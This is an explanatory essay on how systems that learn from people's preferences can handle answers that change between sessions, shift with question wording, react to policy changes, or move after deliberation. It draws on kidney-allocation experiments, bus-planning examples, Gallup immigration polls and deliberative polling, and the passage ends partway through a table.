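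A model can have the right weights and still have a high error rate, because someone who answers close calls at random can't be predicted on them. A rising error rate is better evidence that the weights have changed, since steady randomness would keep it flat. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a single session and tested it on later ones, errors in the least stable group rose significantly for three of the four training sessions. Their regressions imply a rise of only a few percentage points.

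Changes of mind can do more damage when the system picks its own questions. Some systems choose each new pair based on earlier answers, to learn the weights faster. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who adopted entirely new weights partway through 50 questions. With five features, one such method recovered and beat randomly chosen pairs within about 20 questions of the change. With ten features, neither of the two methods did better than random pairs, and they sometimes did worse.

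### Three sessions, three possible systems

Suppose Rosa comes back for two more sessions and chooses the parent less often each time.

| Answers used for training | Parent chosen over one more decade | Parent chosen over two more decades | Weight of a child | Weight of a decade | One child counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 20 years |
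| Second session | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 15 years |
| Third session | 15 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 10 years |
| All three | 59 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 1.93 | 1.29 | 15 years |

If the patient without children would gain 12 more years than the parent, a system trained on the first session or on all three gives the kidney to the parent, while one trained on the last session gives it to the other patient. If the difference is 17 years, only the system trained on the first session chooses the parent. Combining all the answers can produce a view Rosa never held. Here the result is 15 years, which matches her view in the second session, but it would also be 15 if she had gone straight from 20 years to 10.

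Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier answers, the later ones, an average, or none of these when a person's answers change between sessions. They say the choice depends on why the answers changed. They want systems to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection or from adopting new values, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to tiredness or inattention. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that following preferences as they stand at one moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

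Rosa chose the parent 39 times out of 60 in the first session and 21 times in the third, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce. Her record does not show why her choices changed. She may have spent the days in between thinking about patients without children and decided she had been unfair to them, or she may have grown tired of the task and started looking mainly at the years of life.

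The same difficulty arises with the real participants. Those who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case Keswani and colleagues would train on their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Those who kept using many features inconsistently may not have formed a view yet, in which case the system should keep asking. Or they may prefer to judge each case afresh, in which case the system should follow their present views while pointing out the inconsistencies. Keswani and colleagues accept that a person's choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

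### Who decides which changes count

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who always gives the kidney to the parent may want to help parents, or may want to avoid helping them and get it wrong every time. Watching the person for longer would not help, because both explanations predict the same choices. Preferring the simpler explanation would not help either, because the second is about as simple as the first. To rule out the second, a designer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

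The proof applies to a designer who assumes nothing, but some assumptions are hard to dispute. In one of Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, participants chose between a patient who would gain 15 years of life from a kidney and one who would gain none and was certain to reject it. Few people would object to discarding a session in which someone chose the second patient. But when a participant stops taking criminal records into account, researchers may disagree about whether the change reflects fatigue or moral progress, and a hospital that disliked people's later answers could attribute them to fatigue.

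Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried this kind of sorting on the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 cases to the rater having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to problems such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled preference.

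One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as having no preference, because they thought a greeting gave people no plausible basis for one. But some people may care whether a chatbot sounds friendly, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that classifying scores this way requires judgement.

Dropping inconsistent people can also change the outcome. In a separate set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily better judges, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

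Other researchers keep the participants but drop their weaker preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of the 75 comparisons, but in only 59 per cent of the 29 where their first preference had been weak. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences. This makes the data more reliable, but the tests no longer measure how well a model serves people's weaker preferences.

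People sometimes switch answers without making an error or changing their minds. Someone who wants kidneys shared equally between parents and people without children might choose the parent in one pair and deliberately choose the other patient in the next. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that some wishes of this kind cannot be detected from separate paired choices, because the right answer to each depends on who gets the other kidneys. In one of their examples, a person cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about family. A standard learning method detects only the concern for family, and the resulting rule gives everything to the person's relatives.

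People may also change their answers because they are torn. Flanigan and Si reread transcripts of the 20 interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which people talked through three pairs of kidney patients. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18 of the 20. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", the participant said.

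A survey could let people say that they are torn or have no preference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, such answers considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's weights. But these answers would not determine who gets the kidney, and Boerstler and colleagues note that the outcome matters to the patients even if the person surveyed is indifferent between them.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but reasons are not fully reliable either. They asked people who had finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The answers matched the fitted weights least well among those whose choices were steadiest. These people relied on few features but reported relying on more, although the difference between the groups was only borderline significant. A designer could show Rosa two of her conflicting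 choices and ask which one she stands by, but she might pick the one that is easier to defend.

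## Checking whether the answer depends on the wording

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by describing the same question or option in different words. The bus planner has to ask the question in different words and compare the results, because repeating the same wording will not reveal a framing effect.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalency framing gives the same fact in different words, such as 5 per cent unemployment or 95 per cent employment. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations, as when one politician treats a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. Someone who supports an economic plan that leaves 95 per cent of people in work, but opposes it when told that 5 per cent will be out of work, has contradicted themselves,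 so nobody can tell from the two answers whether they want the plan. Someone who would allow the rally until they hear about the safety risk may have learned of a good reason to change their answer.

Two versions of a bus survey question can state the same fact in different words or give respondents different reasons. "Seventy per cent of residents would live within five minutes of a stop" is equivalent to "30 per cent would live further away". "Shorter waits" and "longer walks" may both be true of the frequent network, but the first is a reason for it and the second is a reason against it.

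### Descriptions that mean the same thing

In the best-known experiment on equivalent wordings, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. As Druckman recounts, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group read the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme. When Druckman repeated the experiment with students, 68 per cent chose the certain programme under the first wording and 24 per cent under the second.

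Most later studies have found a smaller effect than the original. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that 36 research teams together put the effect at 53 to 67 per cent of its original size. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, know of no replication that matched the original difference of 50 points, and the smallest difference they found was 18. Gaines found a still smaller effect in autumn 2020, when 1,000 Americans chose between two ways of loosening pandemic rules. The wording changed the share who chose the certain option by only about 5 points, which could have been chance. But most of the 11 other pandemic results that Gaines collected showed effects at least as large as the one the 36 teams found.

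The original descriptions may not have been fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, whereas Gaines wrote "200 of those 600 people". *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) reports that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the people saved, the people lost or both. But incomplete descriptions explain only part of the effect. DeKay repeated the work with 1,697 people and still found an effect when every option gave both numbers (*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, 2026).

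Changing a single verb can also change how people answer. Druckman notes that in the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it. If a city planned to close a street to cars whenever most residents wanted it closed, the outcome could depend on whether it asked them about "not allowing" cars or "forbidding" them.

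Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, tested whether equivalent wordings change how people respond to real public problems. They gave a national sample of Americans facts about school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospitals. Some people read how many Americans had safe water, for example, and others read how many had unsafe water. The negative version made people angrier, more worried and more likely to say the problem deserved the government's attention. In a parallel experiment, people were equally willing to support a policy whether it promised more good outcomes or fewer bad ones.

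These results suggest that wording is more likely to mislead a system when it ranks problems by public concern than when it asks about particular policies. If the water department reports its failures and the schools department reports its successes, residents may seem to care more about water because of how the departments wrote their reports.

Sahn and colleagues also describe a defence of people whose answers change between equivalent wordings. Speakers tend to use negative descriptions when things are going badly, so a listener can reasonably infer something from the choice. Sports commentators, for example, usually talk about a team's losses when it is losing more than expected. Similarly, a resident who reads that 30 per cent of people would live far from a stop may infer that the city considers this a poor figure. It would be reasonable for the resident to answer accordingly, but the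 planner would then be counting its own apparent opinion as the public's.

### Descriptions that stress different considerations

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw the story about free speech were more tolerant of the Klan than those who saw the one about public order. The stories seemed to work by changing how important people thought public order was. Nelson and colleagues found no sign that people were quicker to think of public order, as they would have been if the stories had merely brought it to mind.

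People do not always accept the emphasis in what they read. Druckman describes an experiment in which people read an article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Readers without racial prejudice rejected the argument and became more liberal in their views on race and welfare, apparently because they thought of objections to it.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and by convention call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If opinions follow a bell curve and 50 per cent of people support a plan under one wording, an effect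 of 0.5 would raise support to 69 per cent under another, and 0.2 would raise it to 58 per cent. Even a small effect could therefore reverse the bus planner's majorities of 54 and 56 per cent.

The weak effects on behaviour offer little reassurance to a designer whose system uses only survey answers. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found a similar pattern among 13,544 Americans. Most of the ten messages moved attitudes and support for policies by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none reliably increased donations to environmental causes. Participants read persuasive messages and then answered the same questions, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of rewording a question.

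Wording also affects moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments in which 49,564 participants judged cases described by their good or bad outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.50. All the experiments came from published articles, so the true average is lower if journals preferred striking results. Still, a designer who asks people to choose between kidney patients should not assume that "years of life gained" and "years of life lost" would produce the same weights.

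Designers with limited time should spend it on the words of the question and the answers on offer, rather than on every detail of the survey. Gelman and colleagues discount a series of claims that irrelevant things have large effects on voters, such as the claim that a small American flag in the corner of a screen raises support for Republicans up to eight months later. But they consider it reasonable for people to respond to how politicians frame an issue.

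### Leaving out the option of no change

The list of possible answers can change apparent support more than the wording does. Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration* (2026), a summary of American polls, includes a January 2025 survey in which 65 per cent of registered voters favoured increasing legal immigration and 27 per cent opposed it. The question did not include options for keeping immigration the same or reducing it. Another poll that month offered both options, and only 24 per cent wanted more legal immigration, while 43 per cent thought the number was about right and 30 per cent thought it was too high.

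These polls used different samples and wording, and did not assign people to questions at random, so the missing option may not explain the whole gap. But the figures would be consistent if most of the 43 per cent who were content accept an increase when offered no other option. Adding them to the 24 per cent who wanted more gives 67 per cent, close to the 65 per cent who favoured an increase in the other poll.

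Both questions are valid. The first measures how many people would accept an increase in immigration, and the second measures how many would choose an increase over the alternatives. A system that can leave immigration unchanged needs the second. If the law already required an increase and the government only had to decide whether to repeal it, the first would fit the decision better.

People can combine the answers to a three-way question to suit themselves. In September 2025, 28 per cent of Americans wanted more legal immigration, 23 per cent wanted less and 46 per cent wanted no change. An advocate of immigration could truthfully report that 74 per cent wanted at least the present level, while an opponent could truthfully report that 69 per cent wanted no more than the present level. The system's designers should decide how to combine the answers before they see the results.

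Earlier questions can change the answer too. In a classic example Druckman cites, 36 per cent of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the United States to send back news. When interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should let American reporters in, the figure rose to 73 per cent, probably because people wanted to be even-handed. If the bus planner's figure falls from 54 to 44 per cent, someone should check whether the survey company changed anything that month, including the earlier questions.

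### Asking in several fair wordings

The planner can measure its dependence on wording with a randomised experiment inside the survey.

1. Supporters and opponents of the proposal each draft questions. They keep only the wordings that both sides accept as accurate and fair.
2. Every version offers the options that the city really has, including no change if that is possible.
3. Before anyone sees an answer, the city publishes the wordings and the level of support it needs.
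4. The survey assigns each resident one wording at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else.
5. The city reports the result for every wording, from highest to lowest.

Suppose the city tests two proposals, each in three wordings, with 1,000 residents for each wording. The first is the frequent network. The second is to run buses until two in the morning and raise fares slightly to pay for them. The three wordings of each proposal contain the same facts but open with different ones.

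| Proposal | Opens with the benefit | Gives benefit and cost together | Opens with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent network | 58% | 52% | 44% |
| Night buses | 71% | 66% | 63% |

With samples of this size, chance would usually move each figure by no more than about 3 points, so the frequent network has a real majority under one wording and a real minority under another. Night buses have a majority under all three wordings. The wording probably affects the answers about night buses too, since chance would not usually produce a gap of 8 points between two groups of 1,000. Only the night buses give the system a majority to act on, and if the rules required two-thirds support, they would be undecided too.

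The average of the three figures for the frequent network depends on which wordings the city included. With all three it would be 51.3 per cent, which looks like a narrow majority, but it would be 48 per cent without the first wording and 55 per cent without the third.

A question that gives both sides of the case is also not a safe default, because it still has to put one side first and can have effects of its own. In Gaines's experiment, more people chose the certain option when the question gave both the lives saved and the deaths than when it gave either one alone.

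Both sides can manipulate this procedure. Opponents might propose a harsh wording that they expect to push support below half, and supporters might refuse every wording that mentions the cost, so someone independent would have to settle such disputes. The more wordings a city tries, the more likely it is that one will fall below half by chance, so the number should be small and fixed in advance. Even if three wordings agree, a fourth might not. The city would also need to survey more than its usual 1,000 residents, because if it divided them among three wordings, chance alone could produce gaps of more than 7 points.

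### Whether people had a preference before the question

Many psychologists would say that none of the three figures (58, 52 and 44 per cent) is the right one, because people often construct a preference while answering. Zaller and Feldman offer one account of how this happens, in which people average whatever considerations come to mind. On the strongest version of the view that preferences are constructed, a resident who has never compared the two bus networks has no preference between them until surveyed, and each wording helps to create a different one.

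The opposing argument is that people can construct an answer from values they already hold. A resident who has never heard of the frequent network may care a great deal about getting to hospital appointments, and can work out an answer from that concern.

Another of Druckman's experiments supports this reply. Some students read the disease problem with party labels, such as "the Democrats' Program", instead of neutral ones. They could not have had a settled view about an imaginary disease, but they already had settled party loyalties. When the certain programme carried their own party's name, 74 per cent chose it under the wording about lives saved and 59 per cent under the wording about deaths. When it carried the other party's name, the figures were 29 and 18 per cent. Changing the wording shifted choices by 11 to 15 percentage points, compared with 44 with neutral labels, while changing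 the party's name shifted them by more than 40.

A designer may hope to find something other than party loyalty, and Druckman acknowledges that the experiment cannot show whether party leaders were manipulating their supporters. But it shows that an answer can depend on the wording and still contain information about the person. The bus planner could look for this information by comparing groups of residents. If people without cars favour the frequent network by 15 points more than drivers do under every wording, that difference is probably real, even though the city cannot say what the public as a whole prefers.

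Framing effects also tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice, according to research that Druckman reviews. The city could therefore add a question asking for reasons, though the reasons people give do not always match what influenced them.

A designer can easily justify discarding a wording if it contains a false statement or if tests show that people misread it. Otherwise, it is hard to show that a wording leads people to choose by mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying poor choices: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they make the same kind of choice in a related task that has a right answer. In experiments on risky choices, the three methods identified different choices as mistakes. The paper did not study survey questions,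 but a designer who used one of these methods to choose between wordings could also find that the result depends on the method.

### When fair wordings disagree

If fair wordings produce different winners, the system should treat the public as undecided rather than pick a wording. Picking one would let whoever wrote the question decide the outcome, and the published result would not show this.

Keeping the present network running in the meantime is the simplest course, but it favours the residents who like it, so the system should not describe it as the public's choice. The system should report all three figures and pass the decision to the council. The councillors can then choose a network on their own judgement and defend it as their own decision, without quoting the 58 or 44 per cent figure.

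When a system learns weights from people's answers, the wording of the questions may change its decision in some cases but not others. Suppose researchers describe kidney patients to half of their participants by the years of life each would gain with a transplant, and to the other half by the years each would lose without one. Under the first description, one dependent child counts as much as 20 years of life, and under the second, as much as 12. The system must then choose between a parent of one child and a patient without children. If the patient without children would gain 8 more years than the parent, both sets of weights favour the parent. If the difference is 25 years, both favour the patient without children. Between 12 and 20 years, the answer depends on the description, and the system should leave those cases to the hospital's doctors.

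## Telling a change of mind from a reaction to changed policy

In June 2023, 41 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they wanted immigration decreased, rather than increased or kept "at its present level". A year later the figure was 55 per cent, in 2025 it was 30, and in 2026 it was 29. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) gives the full series back to 1965. A system that deferred to the largest group would have cut immigration in 2023 and 2024, then left it unchanged in 2025 and 2026.

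Chance cannot explain this swing. The figure rose by 14 points and then fell by 25, whereas with samples of Gallup's usual size, about 1,000 adults, chance would rarely move the result by more than 6 points between polls. Only the last change, of a single point, could easily be chance. Gallup asked the same question each time, so a change of wording doesn't explain the swing either.

According to Gallup's *Sharply More Americans Want to Curb Immigration to U.S.* and *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025), support for curbing immigration rose and then fell among Republicans, Democrats and independents, but by very different amounts in each group.

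| Wanted immigration decreased | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 41% | 55% | 30% | 29% |
| Republicans | 73% | 88% | 48% | 48% |
| Independents | 39% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Democrats | 18% | 28% | 16% | 19% |

Conditions at the Mexican border were changing too. Illegal crossings reached a record in late 2023. The government release *DHS Reports Lowest Border Crossings in U.S. History for FY 2026* (2026) puts the highest monthly total under President Biden at 249,740 arrests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the total had fallen to 83,536 by June 2024. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, stepped up enforcement and suspended refugee programmes. Arrests stayed below 9,000 a month from February 2025 to April 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Border Brief April 2026* (2026). At the border, at least, "present level" referred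 to a much lower number in 2025 than it had a year earlier.

### How a fixed wish produces changing answers

A relative preference is a wish for more or less of something than there is now, as opposed to a wish for a fixed level. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public's relative preferences work like a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, write this as

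R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy that people prefer, P is the actual level, and R is their relative preference. People ask for more when R is positive and for less when it is negative.

Suppose a resident thinks 50 buses a day is right for the main street, because fewer would mean long waits and more would mean noise and higher fares. The city runs 60. R is 50 − 60, or −10, and the resident asks for fewer buses. The city then cuts the service to 45. R is now 50 − 45, or 5, and the resident asks for more. The resident's request changed because the service changed, while the number of buses they wanted stayed at 50.

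A real change of mind could produce exactly the same answers.

| | Preferred level | Actual level | Relative preference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 60 | −10 | Fewer |
| Later, if the city cut the service | 50 | 45 | +5 | More |
| Later, if the resident changed their mind | 65 | 60 | +5 | More |

A system that stored only the answers could not tell these two cases apart. It might even mark the resident as unreliable and discount their wishes. It should therefore record the policy in force alongside each answer.

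The record also helps the city find the level people want. If most residents ask for fewer buses at 60 and more at 45, and their preferences have not changed, the right number is somewhere in between, and the city could try 52. Without the record, a system that cut 15 buses whenever people asked for fewer and added 15 whenever they asked for more would alternate between 60 and 45 indefinitely.

The city could also ask residents how many buses they want. That works for buses, but Soroka and Wlezien point out that pollsters rarely ask people what level they want, and that it is hard to imagine people saying how much a government should spend on health.

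### Evidence from government spending

Soroka and Wlezien tested the model with surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. They measured net support for more spending as the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". If the model is right, net support should fall as spending rises.

In all six areas of American spending studied over 26 years (defence, welfare, health, education, the environment and cities), net public support for more spending fell when spending rose. An extra $10 billion for defence, a rise of about 3.3 per cent, lowered net support by about 2.1 points. 18 years of British data showed the same pattern for defence, health, education and roads, though the evidence on roads was weaker.

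The weak point is that nobody had measured the preferred level. Soroka and Wlezien used stand-ins, such as Americans' dislike of Russia for defence spending and unemployment plus inflation for domestic spending. The economic measure did not predict American support for domestic spending. Their results are good evidence that people ask for less after they get more, but not that the preferred level stays the same in the meantime.

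The amount people want seems to drift. Wlezien estimated in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, that American spending has to grow by 2 to 3 per cent a year after inflation just to stop people from asking for more. A planner who assumed that residents would always want 50 buses could likewise fall behind what they want.

People can only react to a policy if they know something about it. In the same interview, Soroka and Wlezien describe their later research on tens of thousands of sentences from American news coverage. The coverage gave people a fairly accurate picture of whether spending on defence, welfare and health was rising or falling, but not spending on education or the environment. People also seemed to respond to coverage built up over several years rather than to each change as it happened. Bus passengers notice a cut the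 same morning, but residents who always drive may not hear of it for a long time. The planner should therefore ask people what service they think they have, as well as whether they want more of it.

### Cycles, lasting shifts and issues that do neither

Public opinion does not behave like a thermostat on every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) distinguish three patterns in American opinion. On issues that regularly divide the two parties, opinion moves in cycles. On issues that rarely divide them, it does not respond to which party is in power. On equality for black people, women and gay people, it has shifted lastingly in one direction.

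Atkinson and colleagues explain the cycles without assuming that people follow government budgets. Most people know which party holds the White House, and that Democrats tend to expand government while Republicans tend to shrink it, so they can guess the direction of policy. Barack Obama's health reform was built around an idea from a conservative research institute and resembled a Republican governor's plan, but the public saw it as liberal because Democrats had proposed and passed it. If this explanation is right, a system should record who is in power as well as what the policy is. Residents might start asking for fewer buses as soon as a mayor known for liking buses takes office, before any timetable has changed.

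*Beyond the Thermostat*, a working paper by Coggins, Stimson and two colleagues, measured whether opinion moved away from the president's party in an average year. It did on 20 of 21 party issues, such as taxes and health, although only about half of these results were statistically significant. On ten issues that divide the parties only occasionally, including crime, public pensions and space exploration, the paper found no significant movement away from the president's party.

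Support for equality rose by between 3.5 and 7 points a decade, depending on the group. Part of the rise came from younger generations replacing older ones. About a quarter of Americans born between 1895 and 1910 said that women should have an equal role with men, compared with 62 per cent of those born between 1975 and 1990. But people also changed their minds as they aged, by about 0.6 points a year on this question. Governments were extending equal rights during the same decades, so if public opinion had worked like a thermostat, reacting against changes in policy, calls to stop would have grown.

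Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues into these groups by their own judgement, and describe their tables as illustrations rather than formal tests. A designer trying to sort a new issue in advance could easily get it wrong. The designer cannot rely on the question's format, because opinion on aid to cities did not follow the thermostatic pattern even when the question asked about more or less of it.

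If a swing in opinion follows a change of government or policy, it will probably reverse, so a system should not treat it as a new long-term instruction. The system may still need to act, because policy can overshoot what people want. In that case it should move policy back in small steps and stop when the calls for change die down. It should adjust promptly to a lasting shift, since waiting only leaves policy further behind. If opinion moves 7 points a decade, a system that learned its weights from a single survey would be well out of date within ten years. If opinion moves on an issue that does not divide the parties, the party in power is unlikely to be the reason, and the designer has to look for another cause.

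A long cycle can look like a lasting shift for years. The share of Americans who wanted immigration increased rose from 14 per cent in 2009 to 34 per cent in 2020. Kustov (2024) recalls in *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration* that advocates cited this kind of trend as proof that restrictive policies were out of step with the public. By 2024 the share had dropped to 16 per cent.

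Waiting for opinion to settle can also become an excuse for ignoring people. In *Trump Closed the Representation Gap on Immigration*, Guenther counts 31 Gallup polls between 2001 and 2025. In 29 of them, more people wanted immigration decreased than increased. A system that dismissed every high level of support for a decrease as the peak of a cycle would have missed how consistent this preference was.

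### How well the thermostat fits the immigration figures

The best evidence for the thermostat here is a prediction made before opinion shifted. In June 2024, Sides, Tesler and Griffin (2024) argued in *Pushed and Pulled* that opinion on immigration had begun to move against whichever president was in office. That summer, Tesler warned in Good Morning America's *Why immigration is a better issue for Trump than it was in 2020* (2024) that mass deportations and limits on legal immigration in a second Trump term would probably push opinion back. Within a year, the share wanting less immigration had fallen by 25 points.

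By 2025 and 2026, opinion had also returned almost exactly to where it was in 2020, towards the end of Trump's first term, when 28 per cent of all adults and 48 per cent of Republicans wanted immigration decreased. We would expect this if people's preferred levels of immigration had not changed and policy was again restrictive. Support for hiring many more border agents also fell, from 76 per cent in 2024 to 59 and then 49 per cent, as crossings stayed low.

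The model could account for the gap between the parties. When policy changes, the only people who switch answers are those whose preferred level lies between the old policy and the new one. People who wanted less than both, or more than both, answer as they did before. If 40 per cent of Republicans wanted a level between those of 2024 and 2025, but only 12 per cent of Democrats did, the model would produce the falls of 40 and 12 points that Gallup found. But since nobody measured the preferred levels, this explanation could be made to fit almost any pair of figures. The gap is also unusual. Wlezien told Grossmann that supporters of different parties respond almost identically on spending.

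The model fits earlier decades poorly. It would predict growing demand for less immigration under Obama, a Democrat, but the share wanting a decrease fell from 50 per cent in 2009 to 38 per cent in 2016. Sides and colleagues reply that opinion on immigration became thermostatic only after the parties moved further apart on the issue. That is plausible, but it means a designer looking at the record in 2016 would have had little reason to expect the swings that followed.

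The timing in 2024 is also hard to explain if people react to the current level, because the demand for less should already have been easing. Arrests at the border had fallen by two-thirds from their peak when Gallup recorded its figure of 55 per cent. According to ABC News' *Border arrests drop 33% to a 46-month low in July*, the government had also halted asylum claims there on 5 June, two days after Gallup began its interviews. The figure would make sense if people were reacting to several years of news, or simply to having a Democratic president.

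Answers to another Gallup question suggest that more than relative preferences changed. Gallup asks whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country, and someone with a fixed view of immigration should give the same answer whether the current level is high or low. Yet the share who called it a good thing rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025, including a 25-point rise among Republicans. In 2026 the share among Republicans fell by 14 points, although they were no more likely than before to want immigration decreased. However, the question refers to the country "today", so some people may have been judging the government's handling of immigration.

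### News coverage and party loyalty

News coverage could explain part of the swing. Sides and colleagues found that the main cable news networks mentioned the border more often under Biden than under Obama or Trump, and that Fox News accounted for most of the mentions. Kustov notes that coverage can be both a cause and an effect of public concern. In Soroka and Wlezien's theory, people learn about policy through news coverage, so coverage is a rival explanation to the thermostat only where it misleads them. If a channel doubled its border reports while crossings fell, its viewers might ask for less immigration even though policy and their preferred level would both lead them to ask for more.

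Party loyalty could explain why Republicans moved most. Republican politicians attacked Biden's handling of the border and, once in office, announced that they had secured it. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* lists changed political messages, the new president and the decline in illegal immigration as likely reasons for the Republican swing. Party loyalty could produce a swing as large as 40 points. In Druckman's experiment with an imaginary disease, putting a party's name on a programme shifted students' choices by more than that, although people probably hold firmer views about immigration.

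The share of Democrats who wanted less immigration rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2024, under a president of their own party. Loyalty to a president explains this rise less easily, but Sides and colleagues point out that Biden and other leading Democrats were also calling for tighter border security by 2024, so Democratic voters may have been following their leaders too.

Gallup's yearly polls cannot separate these explanations, because the president, the policies, the number of border crossings and the parties' messages all changed between June 2024 and June 2025. Gallup also interviews different people each year, so the polls do not show which individuals switched. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every year how much immigration they think there is and how much they want. If people's estimates fell but the amount they wanted stayed the same, the thermostat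 would explain the change. If the amount they wanted changed, they would have changed their minds, though perhaps only because their party had.

Many people could not give a figure for how much immigration they want, but they could say whether they want more or less than in a fixed past year, such as 2019. The bus planner could likewise ask whether residents want more or fewer buses than the city ran under a particular old timetable. Residents who remember that timetable correctly should give the same answer after the city changes the service, unless the number of buses they want has changed.

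## Asking people again after they have deliberated

Residents who ask for more buses may or may not have thought about the cost. A considered preference is what a person says they want after receiving balanced information and discussing the issue. To learn the considered preferences of a whole public, researchers use deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue in organised groups. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

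### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure.

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public and, if they can, a second sample to act as a control group.
2. A committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
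3. Everyone answers a questionnaire before seeing any of the materials.
4. The participants meet, usually over a long weekend. The organisers assign them at random to small groups with a moderator, and the groups agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. The control group, who have had no briefing or discussion, answer it again at about the same time.

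Citizens' juries try to agree on a recommendation, but the groups in a deliberative poll do not have to agree on anything.

Advocates claim that the second questionnaire shows what the whole public would think if it had the time and motive to consider the issue properly. Most people have little reason to study a policy when theirs is one opinion among millions, but in a sample of a few hundred, each opinion counts for more. Posting everyone a leaflet would be cheaper, but Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

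Some advocates make a second claim, about legitimacy. In the tradition that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, a collective decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, and adding up preferences is not enough. Researchers can test parts of the first claim with surveys, but the claim about legitimacy could be true even if every participant returned to their original views the following week.

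### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas for a project called America in One Room. A control group of 844 stayed at home. Both groups rated 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Democrats the other, and most other members of each party who took a side leaned towards their party's end. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) gives some of the changes in support.

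| Proposal | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
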